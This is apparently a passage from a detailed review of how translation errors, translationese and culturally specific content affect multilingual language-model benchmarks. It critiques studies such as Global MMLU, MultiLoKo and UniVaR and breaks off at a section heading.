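Items that a language model marked as having a translation error were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly. The estimated effect of faults in the English originals was smaller, about 3.5 points, and too uncertain to rule out zero.

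The losses are larger in the right-hand column because a translation error lowers a model's score only on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. This suggests that translation errors lower scores more as models improve. For a model that solves nearly every question, as GPT-5 does on MGSM, these errors can account for most of the remaining gap.

The average of about 7 points combines errors with very different effects. In one Slovenian MMLU item, two of the four answer options came out identical, so even a model that knew the answer might have had to guess between them. In an Estonian mathematics problem, workers dressed as Santa's elves became workers dressed as ghosts, a clear mistranslation that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

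The estimate is correlational and could be too high or too low. Solving a question in English is only a rough measure of how easy it is. Among the questions a model solves in English, the harder ones may be more likely both to contain a translation error and to be answered wrongly in Lithuanian, in which case the regression would attribute some of the effect of difficulty to the error. If GPT-5.2 misses an error when marking the questions, the faulty question is counted as clean, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger here.

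### From error rates to a gap between languages

To get from the cost of one error to the effect on a whole test, Thellmann and colleagues multiply by the share of items with errors. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the translation for 63% of the answers:

0.63 × 6.76 points ≈ 4.3 points

The models in the study answered 73.0% of questions correctly in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. If the regression estimate is right and the translation errors cause the losses, they account for 4.3 points, or about 30%, of that gap. The rest could come from the models' weaker command of the other languages, from errors that GPT-5.2 missed, or from stilted but correct translations.

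The same multiplication shows how errors can create a difference between two languages. Suppose a model is equally good at both, but the translator makes errors in 40% of the items in one and 80% in the other. (These rates are invented.)

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items with an error | 40% | 80% |
| Average loss per faulty item | 6.76 points | 6.76 points |
| Loss on the whole test | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

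The model appears 2.7 points worse in language B entirely because of the translations. Replacing 6.76 with the ends of GPT-5.2's confidence interval would give a false gap of between 1.2 and 4.2 points.

The false gap could easily be larger. The calculation assumes that an error lowers scores equally in both languages, but a translator that makes more errors in a language may also make worse ones. If the loss per faulty item in language B were 10 points, the overall loss there would be 8 points and the false gap 5.3. The 6.76 figure comes from European languages and a single translation system, so it is only a rough guide for languages such as Igbo or Wolof.

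### Why rankings of models barely moved

Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict how each of the eight models would have scored if the translations had contained no errors. The predicted scores were about 1 to 4.6 points higher than the actual scores, depending on the model and on the tool that marked the errors. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of almost 1.0 between the actual and predicted rankings.

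This is probably because all the models answered the same faulty questions. Suppose two models would score 70% and 65% on perfect translations into either of the invented languages. Translation errors reduce their scores to 67.3% and 62.3% in language A, and to 64.6% and 59.6% in language B. The better model leads by five points in both languages, so anyone choosing between the models would choose correctly. But anyone comparing the languages would wrongly conclude that both models are worse in language B.

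The near-perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The regression uses one β_T for all models, so it assumes that an error changes every model's odds of success by the same factor. When the team sets *T* to zero, all the models' scores rise together almost automatically. A better test would estimate a separate error effect for each model, or rank the models on the clean items alone and compare that ranking with the one from all items.

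Hupkes and Bogoychev provide better support because they ran the models on both human and machine translations and found almost the same ranking.

### Machine-translated tests in 198 languages

Many human-translated tests cover only a few languages (XNLI, for example, has 15). Choenni and colleagues studied whether machine translation could cover the rest. They used NLLB-200 to translate four tests into 198 languages: XNLI, PAWS-X (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing), XCOPA (choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event) and XStoryCloze (choosing the better ending to a short story). They tested the models XLM-R, BLOOMZ and Aya-101.

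In languages that already had human-translated tests, accuracy on the machine-translated versions differed by only 2.6 points on average. Each model also mostly scored higher on the same languages in both versions. The correlation across languages was above 0.9 in eight of ten combinations of model and test, although it fell to 0.69 for XLM-R on XNLI. The paper concludes from this that machine translation is an acceptable substitute for human translation.

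That is a reasonable conclusion about averages, but the scores for single languages are much less reassuring:

| Test | Language | Model | Human translation (%) | Machine translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Quechua | XLM-R | 49 | 59 |
| XCOPA | Swahili | XLM-R | 66 | 58 |
| XCOPA | Swahili | BLOOMZ | 60 | 63 |
| XCOPA | Swahili | Aya-101 | 79 | 83 |
| XStoryCloze | Burmese | XLM-R | 71 | 70 |
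| XStoryCloze | Burmese | Aya-101 | 94 | 86 |
| XStoryCloze | Russian | XLM-R | 84 | 85 |
| XStoryCloze | Russian | Aya-101 | 90 | 82 |

XCOPA questions have two options, so guessing gets about half of them right. XLM-R does no better than guessing on the human-translated Quechua questions, but its score on the machine-translated ones suggests it has learned something. Choenni and colleagues suspect that some machine translations raise scores because their phrasing stays close to the source language, and that may have happened here.

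Replacing the human translation of XCOPA with a machine translation lowered XLM-R's Swahili score by eight points and raised Aya-101's by four. XLM-R beats BLOOMZ on the human translation but loses to it on the machine translation. On XStoryCloze, switching to machine translation lowered Aya-101's score by an average of 4.7 points across ten languages and XLM-R's by 0.1.

These differences suggest that translation doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points. Aya-101 was the strongest of the three on XStoryCloze, so it had the most correct answers to lose. How the researchers used the models may also explain part of the difference, since they trained XLM-R on English examples of each task but gave the other two models only instructions. Even so, machine translation could change the ranking of two models with similar scores in Swahili.

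#### Which low-resource languages get tested

With scores in so many languages, Choenni and colleagues could also ask whether the few low-resource languages in the original tests are typical. They counted a language as low-resource for a model if it made up less than 0.1% of the model's training data but was not entirely absent. Then they compared the average for the low-resource languages in each original test with the average for all the low-resource languages they had translated it into. All of these scores come from the machine translations:

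| Model and test | Low-resource languages in the original test (%) | All low-resource languages (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, XStoryCloze | 79.4 | 64.5 | 14.9 |
| BLOOMZ, XCOPA | 63.0 | 54.3 | 8.7 |
| XLM-R, XCOPA | 66.4 | 61.7 | 4.7 |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 74.4 | 71.9 | 2.5 |
| Aya-101, XCOPA | 82.8 | 79.8 | 3.0 |
| Aya-101, XStoryCloze | 85.5 | 86.4 | −0.9 |

For BLOOMZ and XLM-R, the usual selection of test languages makes low-resource performance look better than it is. A plausible reason is that test makers need professional translators, so they pick languages such as Swahili that have many speakers and an established written form. Those languages also tend to have more and better text for models to learn from. The original tests were much more representative of high-resource languages. XLM-R averaged 82.2% on XNLI in the high-resource languages of the original test and 81.5%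 in all high-resource languages.

Aya-101 is an exception. On XStoryCloze, its average was slightly higher across all the low-resource languages than across the original selection, and on a simplified version of XNLI it was two points higher. The usual choice of languages therefore doesn't inflate every model's score, and evaluators have to check the size of the effect for each model.

All four tests ask a model to choose between two or three options, so it has a good chance of answering correctly even when part of the question is garbled. Choenni and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for more complicated tasks, and they had more trouble translating question-answering tests. The models they tested are also much weaker than current ones. Stronger models get more questions right, so translation errors could cause them to lose more points.

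Translation errors may also help explain the lower averages for the wider set of languages. NLLB-200 translated all the questions and handles some of the added languages badly, so part of BLOOMZ's drop from 79.4% to 64.5% could come from faulty questions. Choenni and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between translation quality and model scores, which counts against this explanation. But they measured quality with chrF++ on 100 FLORES sentences per language, which is a poor guide to errors in the test questions. Human translations of one test into five or six of the added languages would show how much of the drop comes from translation errors.

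## What differs even when the translation is correct

A translated question can be free of errors and still differ from one a native speaker would have written. Its wording may be slightly odd, or it may ask about another country's laws, history or morals. Better translation can fix the wording, but replacing a question about US law with one about Kenyan law means writing a new question.

For current models, the measured effects of style are mostly small and are not all in the same direction. Content has a larger effect, at least in tests of knowledge.

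### How translated text gives itself away

The linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term "translationese" in 1986. Besides carrying over patterns from the source language, translators tend to simplify, spell out what the original left implicit, and follow the conventions of the new language very closely. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), machine translations also have less varied sentence structures than human translations, and fewer different words and word forms than native text. Language models translate less literally than earlier systems did, but even good machine translation differs detectably from native writing.

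A simple classifier trained on examples of translated and original text can tell them apart. Some classifiers can also identify the language a text was translated from. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) trained a classifier on English questions about pictures, some written by people and some produced by round-trip translation. The classifier identified 87% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

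The same study found that style could change models' answers. Twelve models trained on human-written questions averaged 56.9% on the original English test and 50.4% on a round-trip version. When trained on round-trip questions instead, they averaged 55.1% and 52.8%, so some of the original drop came from unfamiliar wording. To see how much translation errors contributed, two Korean speakers checked 200 questions translated from Korean. A model had answered these questions wrong after training on human text and right after training on translated text. More than 60% had no serious translation error.

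### The shortcut that translation removed

The best-known translation artefact that involves no error comes from XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence (the *premise*) implies another (the *hypothesis*). Professionals translated the two separately. Suppose the English premise is "The children left the house early" and the hypothesis is "The children left early". A Spanish translator might use "salieron" for "left" in the premise and "se fueron" in the hypothesis. Both translations are correct, but the Spanish sentences share fewer words than the English ones.

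Translation can reduce the number of words that the two sentences in a pair share. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that this mattered because models of the time used shared words as a shortcut. In the English training examples, when two sentences had many words in common, the first often implied the second. A third of the test pairs are implications in every language, but XLM-R labelled 32.4% of the English pairs as implications and only 27.0% of the translated ones.

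To test this explanation, the team trained XLM-R on the same English examples after translating them into Finnish and back, again one sentence at a time. The share of translated pairs it labelled as implications rose to 33.1%. Its average accuracy in the 14 other languages rose from 80.4% to 82.7%, while its English accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.5%. The gap between English and the other languages shrank from 10.0 points to 6.8, although the training data included no new languages.

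They also had native speakers write a new test in Spanish. Training on the round-trip examples barely changed accuracy on it (81.0% before, 80.8% after), but raised accuracy on XNLI's translated Spanish from 85.5% to 86.5%. So the benefit came from adapting to translated text, and XNLI had understated the models' ability in other languages.

The comparison with English was unfair because the English questions still let models rely on shared words. That reliance is a fault in the model, though, and arguably translation only exposed it. Translators can reduce the problem by translating all parts of a question together. On MLQA, a reading test whose translators saw the sentence containing each answer, training on round-trip text did not clearly improve models' results in the test's own languages.

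### Whether current models score translated text differently

Current language models are usually tested with instructions alone, without training on thousands of English examples of the task, so they may rely less on shortcuts like this one. Lin and colleagues tested how style affects these models by having DeepSeek rewrite 119 translated Chinese MMLU questions in more natural Chinese without changing their meaning or answers. Five models scored 2.5 points higher on average with the rewritten questions (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +7.1). If traces of English had been helping the models, removing them should have lowered the scores. Two people checked 50 of the rewrites and rejected four. On the remaining 46, the gain was only 0.9 points.

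The paper puts more weight on a contrast between two groups of questions, but this contrast is weak evidence about style. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions chosen as likely to carry strong traces of English, and fell by 1.5 points on questions chosen as unlikely to. The team chose both groups by how three OpenAI models had answered. For each question in the first group, all three models had been right in English and at least one had been wrong in Chinese. For the second group, all three had been right in both languages. Any change of wording would therefore tend to raise scores on the first group, while these three models' scores on the second could not rise.

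A formatting mistake had a more visible effect. In an earlier run, each rewritten option had its letter twice ("A. A."), and Chinese and American models seemed to react differently to natural wording. That difference disappeared when the team corrected the prompts and excluded one model that often gave no readable answer.

Style may matter more for open-ended answers. In the round-trip experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, the growth in Aya Expanse 8B's lead depended on the translator. It was 0.02 with Google Translate, 0.05 with Command A, 0.06 with NLLB-200 and 0.14 with Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family. Translation quality doesn't explain the last figure, since NLLB-200's translations scored slightly lower than the 32B model's. Evaluators should therefore avoid translating prompts with a model from the same family as one they are testing.

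Translationese can also affect the judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, showed GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages. One text in each pair was a human reference, and the other was a round-trip translation of it. They showed every pair in both orders and kept only the cases where GPT-4o made the same choice twice. Their measure of bias is the share of these choices that went to the machine version:

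bias = consistent choices of the machine text / all consistent choices

The bias was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. Judges were also more likely to choose the machine text when a model's internal representation of it was more English-like, or when the model could predict it more easily from an English translation.

These results don't necessarily mean that judges prefer translationese. A judge that couldn't tell the texts apart, perhaps because its Yoruba was poor, would pick the machine version half the time, so only a share above 0.5 shows a preference for it. The "human" texts in this first experiment were also mostly translations, because they came from Belebele, a reading test that professionals translated from English. Zhang and colleagues later found the bias in summaries and open-ended answers too. A judge they trained to ignore it showed 56%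 to 80% less bias than a judge with ordinary training. In low-resource languages, a judge may fail to penalise an answer that reads like a poor translation.

### Questions that belong to another country

MMLU is the most heavily studied example of content that doesn't travel. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 annotators read 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three people marked whether each question required any of the following:

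- cultural knowledge, such as a group's customs, beliefs or art
- geographic knowledge, such as facts about a particular region
- knowledge of a dialect of English, such as slang or regional idioms

A label counted if at least half of the annotators applied it. Questions with at least one of the three labels are *culturally sensitive*, and the rest are *culturally agnostic*. By this rule, 792 questions (28%) are sensitive. Of those tied to a single region, 84.9% concern North America or Europe, and of those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concern Western culture. One subject, Moral Scenarios, requires judgments by "moral standards in the US". Even a perfect Hindi translation would keep that requirement, so a model that answered by Indian standards could lose points.

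Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions and again on each subset. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the culturally agnostic questions alone, and 5.7 did on the culturally sensitive ones alone. They conclude that culturally sensitive questions distort rankings.

That comparison exaggerates the role of culture. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The subsets also differ in subject. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics account for 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the agnostic ones. A model that is better at history than at physics would rank higher on the sensitive subset even if culture made no difference.

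In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues compared the two subsets using 29 models and translations into five languages. The model rankings were almost the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94. But even MMLU's sensitive questions mostly test knowledge of the United States, so the agreement doesn't show how the models would rank on questions about Estonia.

### Translated MMLU against seven native tests

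To find that out, Thellmann and colleagues compared translated MMLU with native benchmarks in Swedish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Danish. DeepL had produced all the translations. The 29 models ranged from under 1.7 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. The native tests were:

- Skolprov: 545 questions from Sweden's university entrance test and its licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists
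- Exam-ET: 1,614 questions from Estonian school exams
- INCLUDE: questions from local exams, 534 in Lithuanian and 224 in Estonian, which count as two separate tests
- NRK-Quiz: 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster
- DanishCitizenTest: 668 questions from the tests for Danish citizenship and residence
- SwedishFacts: 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events

Agreement between rankings is not enough to show that a translated test can replace a native one. Strong models do well on nearly everything, so two tests can rank models alike even if they measure different things. For example, a Swedish spelling test and a Swedish chemistry exam might produce fairly similar rankings.

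The study therefore asked whether translated MMLU predicts native scores better than simpler facts about the models do. It first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele in the same language. Then it added the translated MMLU score:

First prediction: native score = a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele

Second prediction: native score = a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele + d × translated MMLU

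*a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the values that fit the data most closely. *R²* is the share of the differences between models' native scores that a prediction accounts for, and *ΔR²* is the increase from the first prediction to the second. Skolprov's *ΔR²* of .128 means that translated MMLU accounted for a further 12.8% of the differences.

| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Rank agreement (tau) | ΔR² | Evidence of added prediction |
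|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | .128 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | .024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | .076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | .041 | Robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.82 | .009 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | .059 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | .035 | Not significant (p = .242) |

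"Robust" means that the improvement was significant and stayed so when the team left out any one of the 17 model families. The Danish result lost significance when they left out any one of Cohere, Llama or Qwen. The percentages in the second column come from GPT-5.2, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a sample. Most of its errors were questions it wrongly called sensitive.

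ΔR² depends on how much variation the first prediction leaves unexplained, so it doesn't directly rank how well translated MMLU works. For Exam-ET, size and reading ability already explained 95.4% of the variation, so translated MMLU could explain at most the remaining 4.6%, and it explained about half of that. ΔR² is higher for SwedishFacts, at .035, but the reported p-value implies that all three predictors together explain only about 39% of the variation. With so much left unexplained and only 29 models, an increase of .035 could easily be chance.

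Thellmann and colleagues see translated MMLU as most useful when the native test covers similar school and university material, and least useful when it covers local facts. The results at the two ends of the table fit this pattern well, but those in the middle fit it less well. Translated MMLU did well with the Norwegian quiz, even though 86% of the quiz's questions are culturally sensitive, and less well with the Estonian INCLUDE test, where only 17% are. The Estonian test has just 224 questions, so its ranking of models is less certain. A high share of local questions therefore doesn't by itself rule out using translated MMLU to rank models.

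The weak result for SwedishFacts may partly reflect its open-ended format, which no other test in the study shared. A model might know a Swedish politician's name well enough to recognise it in a list but not to produce it. The Danish citizenship test suggests that local content matters too, because it is multiple-choice and translated MMLU still added very little. Separating the two causes would require repeating the SwedishFacts questions with answer options.

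The study also checked whether translated MMLU was only measuring what models know from the English version. With English MMLU scores added as a predictor, the translated scores still significantly improved the prediction for every test except SwedishFacts (p = .092). These results cover DeepL and five northern European languages, and nobody has run the same comparison for Hausa or Khmer.

### How far local questions move a language's score

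Models can keep the same ranking even when a change in the content of the questions greatly changes the score for a language. Hupkes and Bogoychev measured this with MultiLoKo, which has 500 questions for each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions about popular Wikipedia topics, after discarding subjects that are well known worldwide. Professional translators also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages.

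The *locality effect* is a model's score on the local questions minus its score on the translated English ones, in the same language. These are the extremes across languages for three of the models:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −22 | +14 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −21 | +15 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −13 | +17 | +0.6 |

GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on the translated questions than on the local ones in one language, and 14 points lower in another. The averages are near zero because the positive and negative differences cancel out. The published results used 250 questions per set, so at scores of around 34%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 8 points, which is too small to explain either extreme.

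Replacing local questions with translated ones didn't change the ranking of the models, but it changed which languages looked hardest. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rank correlation between the languages' difficulty on local questions and their difficulty on translated ones was only 0.54. A developer who used the translated questions to decide which languages needed work could pick the wrong ones.

### Why native tests cannot replace parallel ones

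These results might suggest that evaluators should drop translated tests. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, which found that translated tests correlated less with human judgments than native ones did (0.47 against 0.68). Thellmann and colleagues point out that the survey didn't adjust for the general strength of the models, so part of this difference may have another cause.

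A more basic limitation of native tests is that each language gets different questions. A model that scores 70% on an Estonian school exam and 60% on a Danish citizenship test isn't necessarily better at Estonian, because the Danish test may be harder. In MultiLoKo, Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, ahead of many with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions.

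Differences in content can also change how models rank. Lin and colleagues compared scores on MMLU translated into Chinese with scores on the Chinese part of INCLUDE. GPT-4o scored 78.4% on the translated test and 78.2% on the native one, while Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 72.7% and 85.1%. Qwen-Max may understand natural Chinese better than translated Chinese, or it may know more about what Chinese regional exams cover. The scores don't show which explanation is right because the two tests have no questions in common.

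Measuring a gap between languages requires the same questions in both, but the questions don't have to be written in English first. Hupkes and Bogoychev also had the local questions translated into English. Averaged over the models, Bengali ranked as the 26th easiest language with its original questions and the 4th easiest with the English translations. The models could evidently answer many of these questions but had trouble in Bengali. In most other languages, the models did better in the local language than in English, by an average of 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Questions originally written in English couldn't have revealed this advantage for local knowledge, though some of it may come from flaws in the English translations.

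Writing the questions in the other language reverses the effect of translation on the measured gap. Suppose a model's true gap between English and Swahili is 10 points, and translation lowers any score by 3. The measured gap is 13 points if the questions are written in English and translated into Swahili, but 7 if they are written in Swahili and translated into English. An evaluator who uses equal numbers of both gets 10, as long as translation lowers scores by about the same amount in each direction. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing the questions in a third language and translating them into all the languages being compared, which also avoids favouring English.

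| Kind of test | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | How much worse does a model do in Swahili than in English on the same material? Which model does best on that material? | Whether the model knows what Swahili speakers need it to know |
| Native | How well does a model handle local material, and which model does so best? | Whether the model is better in one language than in another |
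| Native, with an English translation | Does a model know local facts but fail to use them in the local language? | How much the English translation lowers the English score |
| Written in several languages and translated into all of them | How large is the gap between languages when no single country supplies the content? | Whether translation costs the same in every direction |

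## Translating models' answers into English to compare their values

Questions about values have no answer key, so to find out whether a chatbot expresses different values in Indonesian and in French, an evaluator has to compare the answers themselves. This is easier when they are all in one language. Cahyawijaya and colleagues built UniVaR ("Universal Value Representation") to compare values across 25 languages, using NLLB-200 to translate every answer into English. UniVaR identifies which model and language an answer came from far more often than chance would. But NLLB-200 may produce similar patterns in everything it translates from one language, and the published tests don't show how much of UniVaR's success comes from those patterns.

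### From 87 values to a million answers

The pipeline has six steps:

1. The team collected 87 values, such as individualism versus collectivism, from five sources, including the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs.
2. Language models wrote 50 questions for each value. After removing irrelevant ones by hand, the team had 4,296. One asks whether it is better to share the credit for a success or to take it all.
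3. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, paraphrased each question four times, for a total of 21,480.
4. The 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 translated the questions out of English.
5. Fifteen models, including ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Aya 101, answered in the languages they support.
6. NLLB-200 translated the non-English questions and answers into English.

Eight of the models supplied about a million question–answer pairs for training, and the team kept the other seven for testing. The study treats each of the 127 model–language combinations as a separate source, so ChatGPT in Chinese and ChatGPT in English count as two.

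UniVaR is an *encoder*, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Training adjusts it so that answers from the same combination get similar numbers and answers from different combinations get different ones. At each step, the team draws B examples. Each example consists of two sets of question–answer pairs from one combination, and training reduces this quantity:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

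Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the first set in example i and the second set in example j, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. L falls when the two sets from one combination become more alike (sᵢᵢ rises) or when sets from different combinations become less alike (sᵢⱼ falls).

The formula has no term for values, so any feature that ChatGPT's Chinese answers share lowers L if answers from other combinations lack it, whether that feature is the values they express or something else.

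### What a score of 20% means

The team tested UniVaR on questions drawn from four sources. Three are established questionnaires, and one of those, the World Values Survey, had also supplied some of the training values. In this "value identification" task, a program has to work out which of the 127 combinations produced an answer. The nearest-neighbour method looks at the 50 most similar answers whose origin is known and picks the most common origin. The team also trained a simple linear classifier on the encoders' numbers:

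| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Nomic Embed (the encoder UniVaR was built from) | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| LaBSE (the best of the other encoders) | 4.0% | 11.8% |
| UniVaR | 20.4% | 18.7% |

UniVaR's lead is much smaller with the linear classifier. General-purpose encoders evidently capture a good deal of information about where an answer came from, but in a form that a nearest-neighbour classifier can't easily use.

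Despite its name, the task doesn't test for values. An encoder that always recognised the source language but couldn't tell the models apart would score 25/127, or 19.7%, which is almost exactly UniVaR's score. (If a language has five models, the encoder would be right for one combination in five, so each of the 25 languages adds the equivalent of one correct combination.) UniVaR probably doesn't work this way, since it is likely to recognise some models and miss some languages. But the score alone doesn't show whether an encoder captures values or is just good at detecting source languages. Counting how many wrong guesses had the right language would be a first step towards separating the two.

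### The map of languages

Cahyawijaya and colleagues then plotted the answers with UMAP, which reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions. Answers in the same language mostly cluster together, even when they come from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near one another, as do German, French and Spanish, and also Indonesian, Malay and Arabic. English is some distance from the other Western European languages. They attribute the three groups to shared Confucian and Buddhist values, European values, and Islamic values, respectively, and note that English-speaking countries also form a separate group on the World Values Survey's cultural map.

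Translation could also explain each of these patterns. English was the only language whose answers never went through NLLB-200, so it would stand apart even if every model expressed identical values in every language. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 translates Chinese, Japanese and Korean into English worse than it does any of the other languages except Quechua. Their chrF++ scores are between 55 and 57, while most of the others score above 60. The answers in these three languages may lie close together partly because their translations have similar flaws. If so, Thai, which scores 57, should be nearby too.

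Arabic's grouping with Indonesian and Malay is the best evidence for the paper's reading, because Arabic is unrelated to the other two and translation would be less likely to make them look alike. But ChatGPT is the only model in the paper's list that answered in Malay. UMAP also preserves close neighbours better than long distances, so the gaps between clusters are a poor measure of how far apart two languages are.

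### What translation removes and what it leaves

Cahyawijaya and colleagues translated the answers into English to keep language from becoming a confounder. Without this sensible precaution, an encoder could distinguish Chinese from French by the characters alone, without learning anything about values. In notes on the released code, the team writes that paraphrasing also helps to avoid "language-specific markers". But Mixtral paraphrased the English questions before NLLB-200 translated them, so paraphrasing can't remove markers that the translation added later.

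Some of those marks appear in the paper's examples. One answer translated from Indonesian advises a user to talk to a friend and so "strengthen the hub". The original probably broke off partway through *hubungan*, the Indonesian word for relationship. Fragments like this have nothing to do with values, but an encoder could use them to identify answers translated from Indonesian.

Grammatical patterns in an English translation can be enough to identify the original language. Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017), in *Found in Translation*, studied European Parliament speeches that professionals had translated into English. Using only sequences of three parts of speech (such as article, adjective, noun), a classifier identified the original language of 1,000-word passages 75.6% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing among the 14 languages. Most mistakes were between related languages. The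 researchers also used the translations to sort the original languages into Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic branches, which suggests that grammar alone can produce a plausible map of languages.

Translation software also leaves traces of the original language. Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, translated sentences from nine languages into English and mixed in original English text. With passages of 5 to 50 words, their classifier identified which of the ten languages the text came from 34% of the time for Google's translations and 44% for Microsoft's. With more than 1,000 words, it was right over 99% of the time. These figures partly reflect subject matter, because the sentences came from news sites and Wikipedia in each language, and a German page is more likely to mention Munich. The translation systems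 are also several years old. Still, accuracy rises steeply with length, and UniVaR's training compares sets of up to five answers, which can provide more text than a single answer.

The questions are another possible source of marks. NLLB-200 translated each one from English into the test language and back, so every model tested in Korean has the same reworded questions attached to its answers. UniVaR encodes these questions along with the answers, although none of the tested models wrote them.

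An experiment with Phi-2, a small model trained mainly on English, shows how hard it is to separate opinions from wording. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained Phi-2 to prefer other models' Chinese answers to their English ones, and its position on the map moved from the English cluster towards the Chinese one. Some of its opinions changed. Before the training, Phi-2 said it was "not very important" that friends and family can rely on you completely, and afterwards it said this was "very important". But its English also began to read like a translation, with one answer from late in training saying that laughing at jokes can "promote the promotion of friendship". Either change could have caused the move.

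### The authors' two checks

For the first check, the team used questions unrelated to values from LIMA, a collection of general requests, such as one to write a search algorithm in Python. UniVaR's accuracy at identifying the source of the answers fell from 20.4% to about 2.6%. If it were detecting traces that NLLB-200 leaves in any kind of text, it should have identified the source of these answers too. The other encoders scored between 2.6% and 6.6%, so the LIMA answers contain clues to their origin that UniVaR mostly doesn't capture.

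This is good evidence against a universal detector of translated text, and against the idea that UniVaR simply recognises each model's general style. It doesn't rule out a detector that works only on advice. UniVaR's training text was all about personal and moral questions, and the marks of translation in a paragraph about family duty may differ from those in a programming answer. According to *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016), classifiers that detect translated text often drop to around 60% accuracy on a new kind of text, where guessing would get 50%. UniVaR could fail on LIMA for the same reason.

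The second check, in an appendix, tests for translationese directly. The team tried to identify the original language of European Parliament speeches from their English translations, using two input formats. In the first, the encoder received only the published translation. In the second, it received a question and answer, like UniVaR's training data. The question asked for a paraphrase of a machine translation of the sentence, and the answer was the published translation.

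| Encoder | Published translation only | Question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| UniVaR | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| GloVe (word-based) | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Six other encoders | 14.7–17.6% | 20.0–27.0% |

The paper concludes that UniVaR captures much less translationese than other encoders do, and the table supports this for most of them. But the first format uses published translations written by people, so it can't show whether UniVaR is sensitive to machine translation. UniVaR's accuracy doubles in the second format, which includes machine translation. The rise could come from the machine-translated text or from the familiar format, because the team changed both at once.

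The paper doesn't state how many languages the test included. In the first format, UniVaR's top five guesses contained the right language 59% of the time. Five random guesses among eight languages would contain it 62.5% of the time, so there were probably at least nine languages, and a single random guess would be right 11% of the time or less. The 8.4% may therefore be no better than chance, but the 17.1% is above it. In the format closest to its actual use, UniVaR picks up some information about the source language from text in which no model expressed any values.

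### Two readings of Aya and JAIS

Aya and the Arabic-English model JAIS were trained on large amounts of translated text. On the UniVaR map, each model's positions are similar across its languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues take this to mean that the models express similar values in every language, which they describe on their conference poster as "less cultural relevance" to the places where the languages are spoken. Their interpretation is plausible, because a model trained on Hindi answers translated from English could easily pick up the opinions in them.

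Another possibility is that only the wording is similar. If Aya writes Hindi that follows English phrasing, NLLB-200 can turn it back into ordinary English with few traces of Hindi. Aya's answers would then look alike on the map even if they gave different advice.

Other models do write text that resembles translations. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell original from human-translated text, then ran them on text that models had written directly in each language. The German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts and 37.6% of Llama 3.3's as translated. In Spanish the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The researchers didn't test Aya or JAIS, and they suggest translated training data only as one possible cause. A native speaker marked none of a small sample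 of Gemini's German sentences as translated, so the signs can be too subtle for a reader to notice.

The Aya result also counts against the strongest version of the translation explanation. Training treated Aya's Arabic and Hindi answers as separate sources and pushed them apart. If NLLB-200 left a strong mark on everything it translated from Arabic, the encoder could have used that mark to separate them. So the marks are either fairly weak or depend on how natural the original Arabic was. The JAIS result is similar but covers only two languages, one of which needed no translation.

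Bilingual readers could test the two interpretations by recording what each original answer recommends, without seeing its translation. If Aya gives the same advice in Arabic and Hindi, the paper's interpretation is probably right.

### Controls that would settle more

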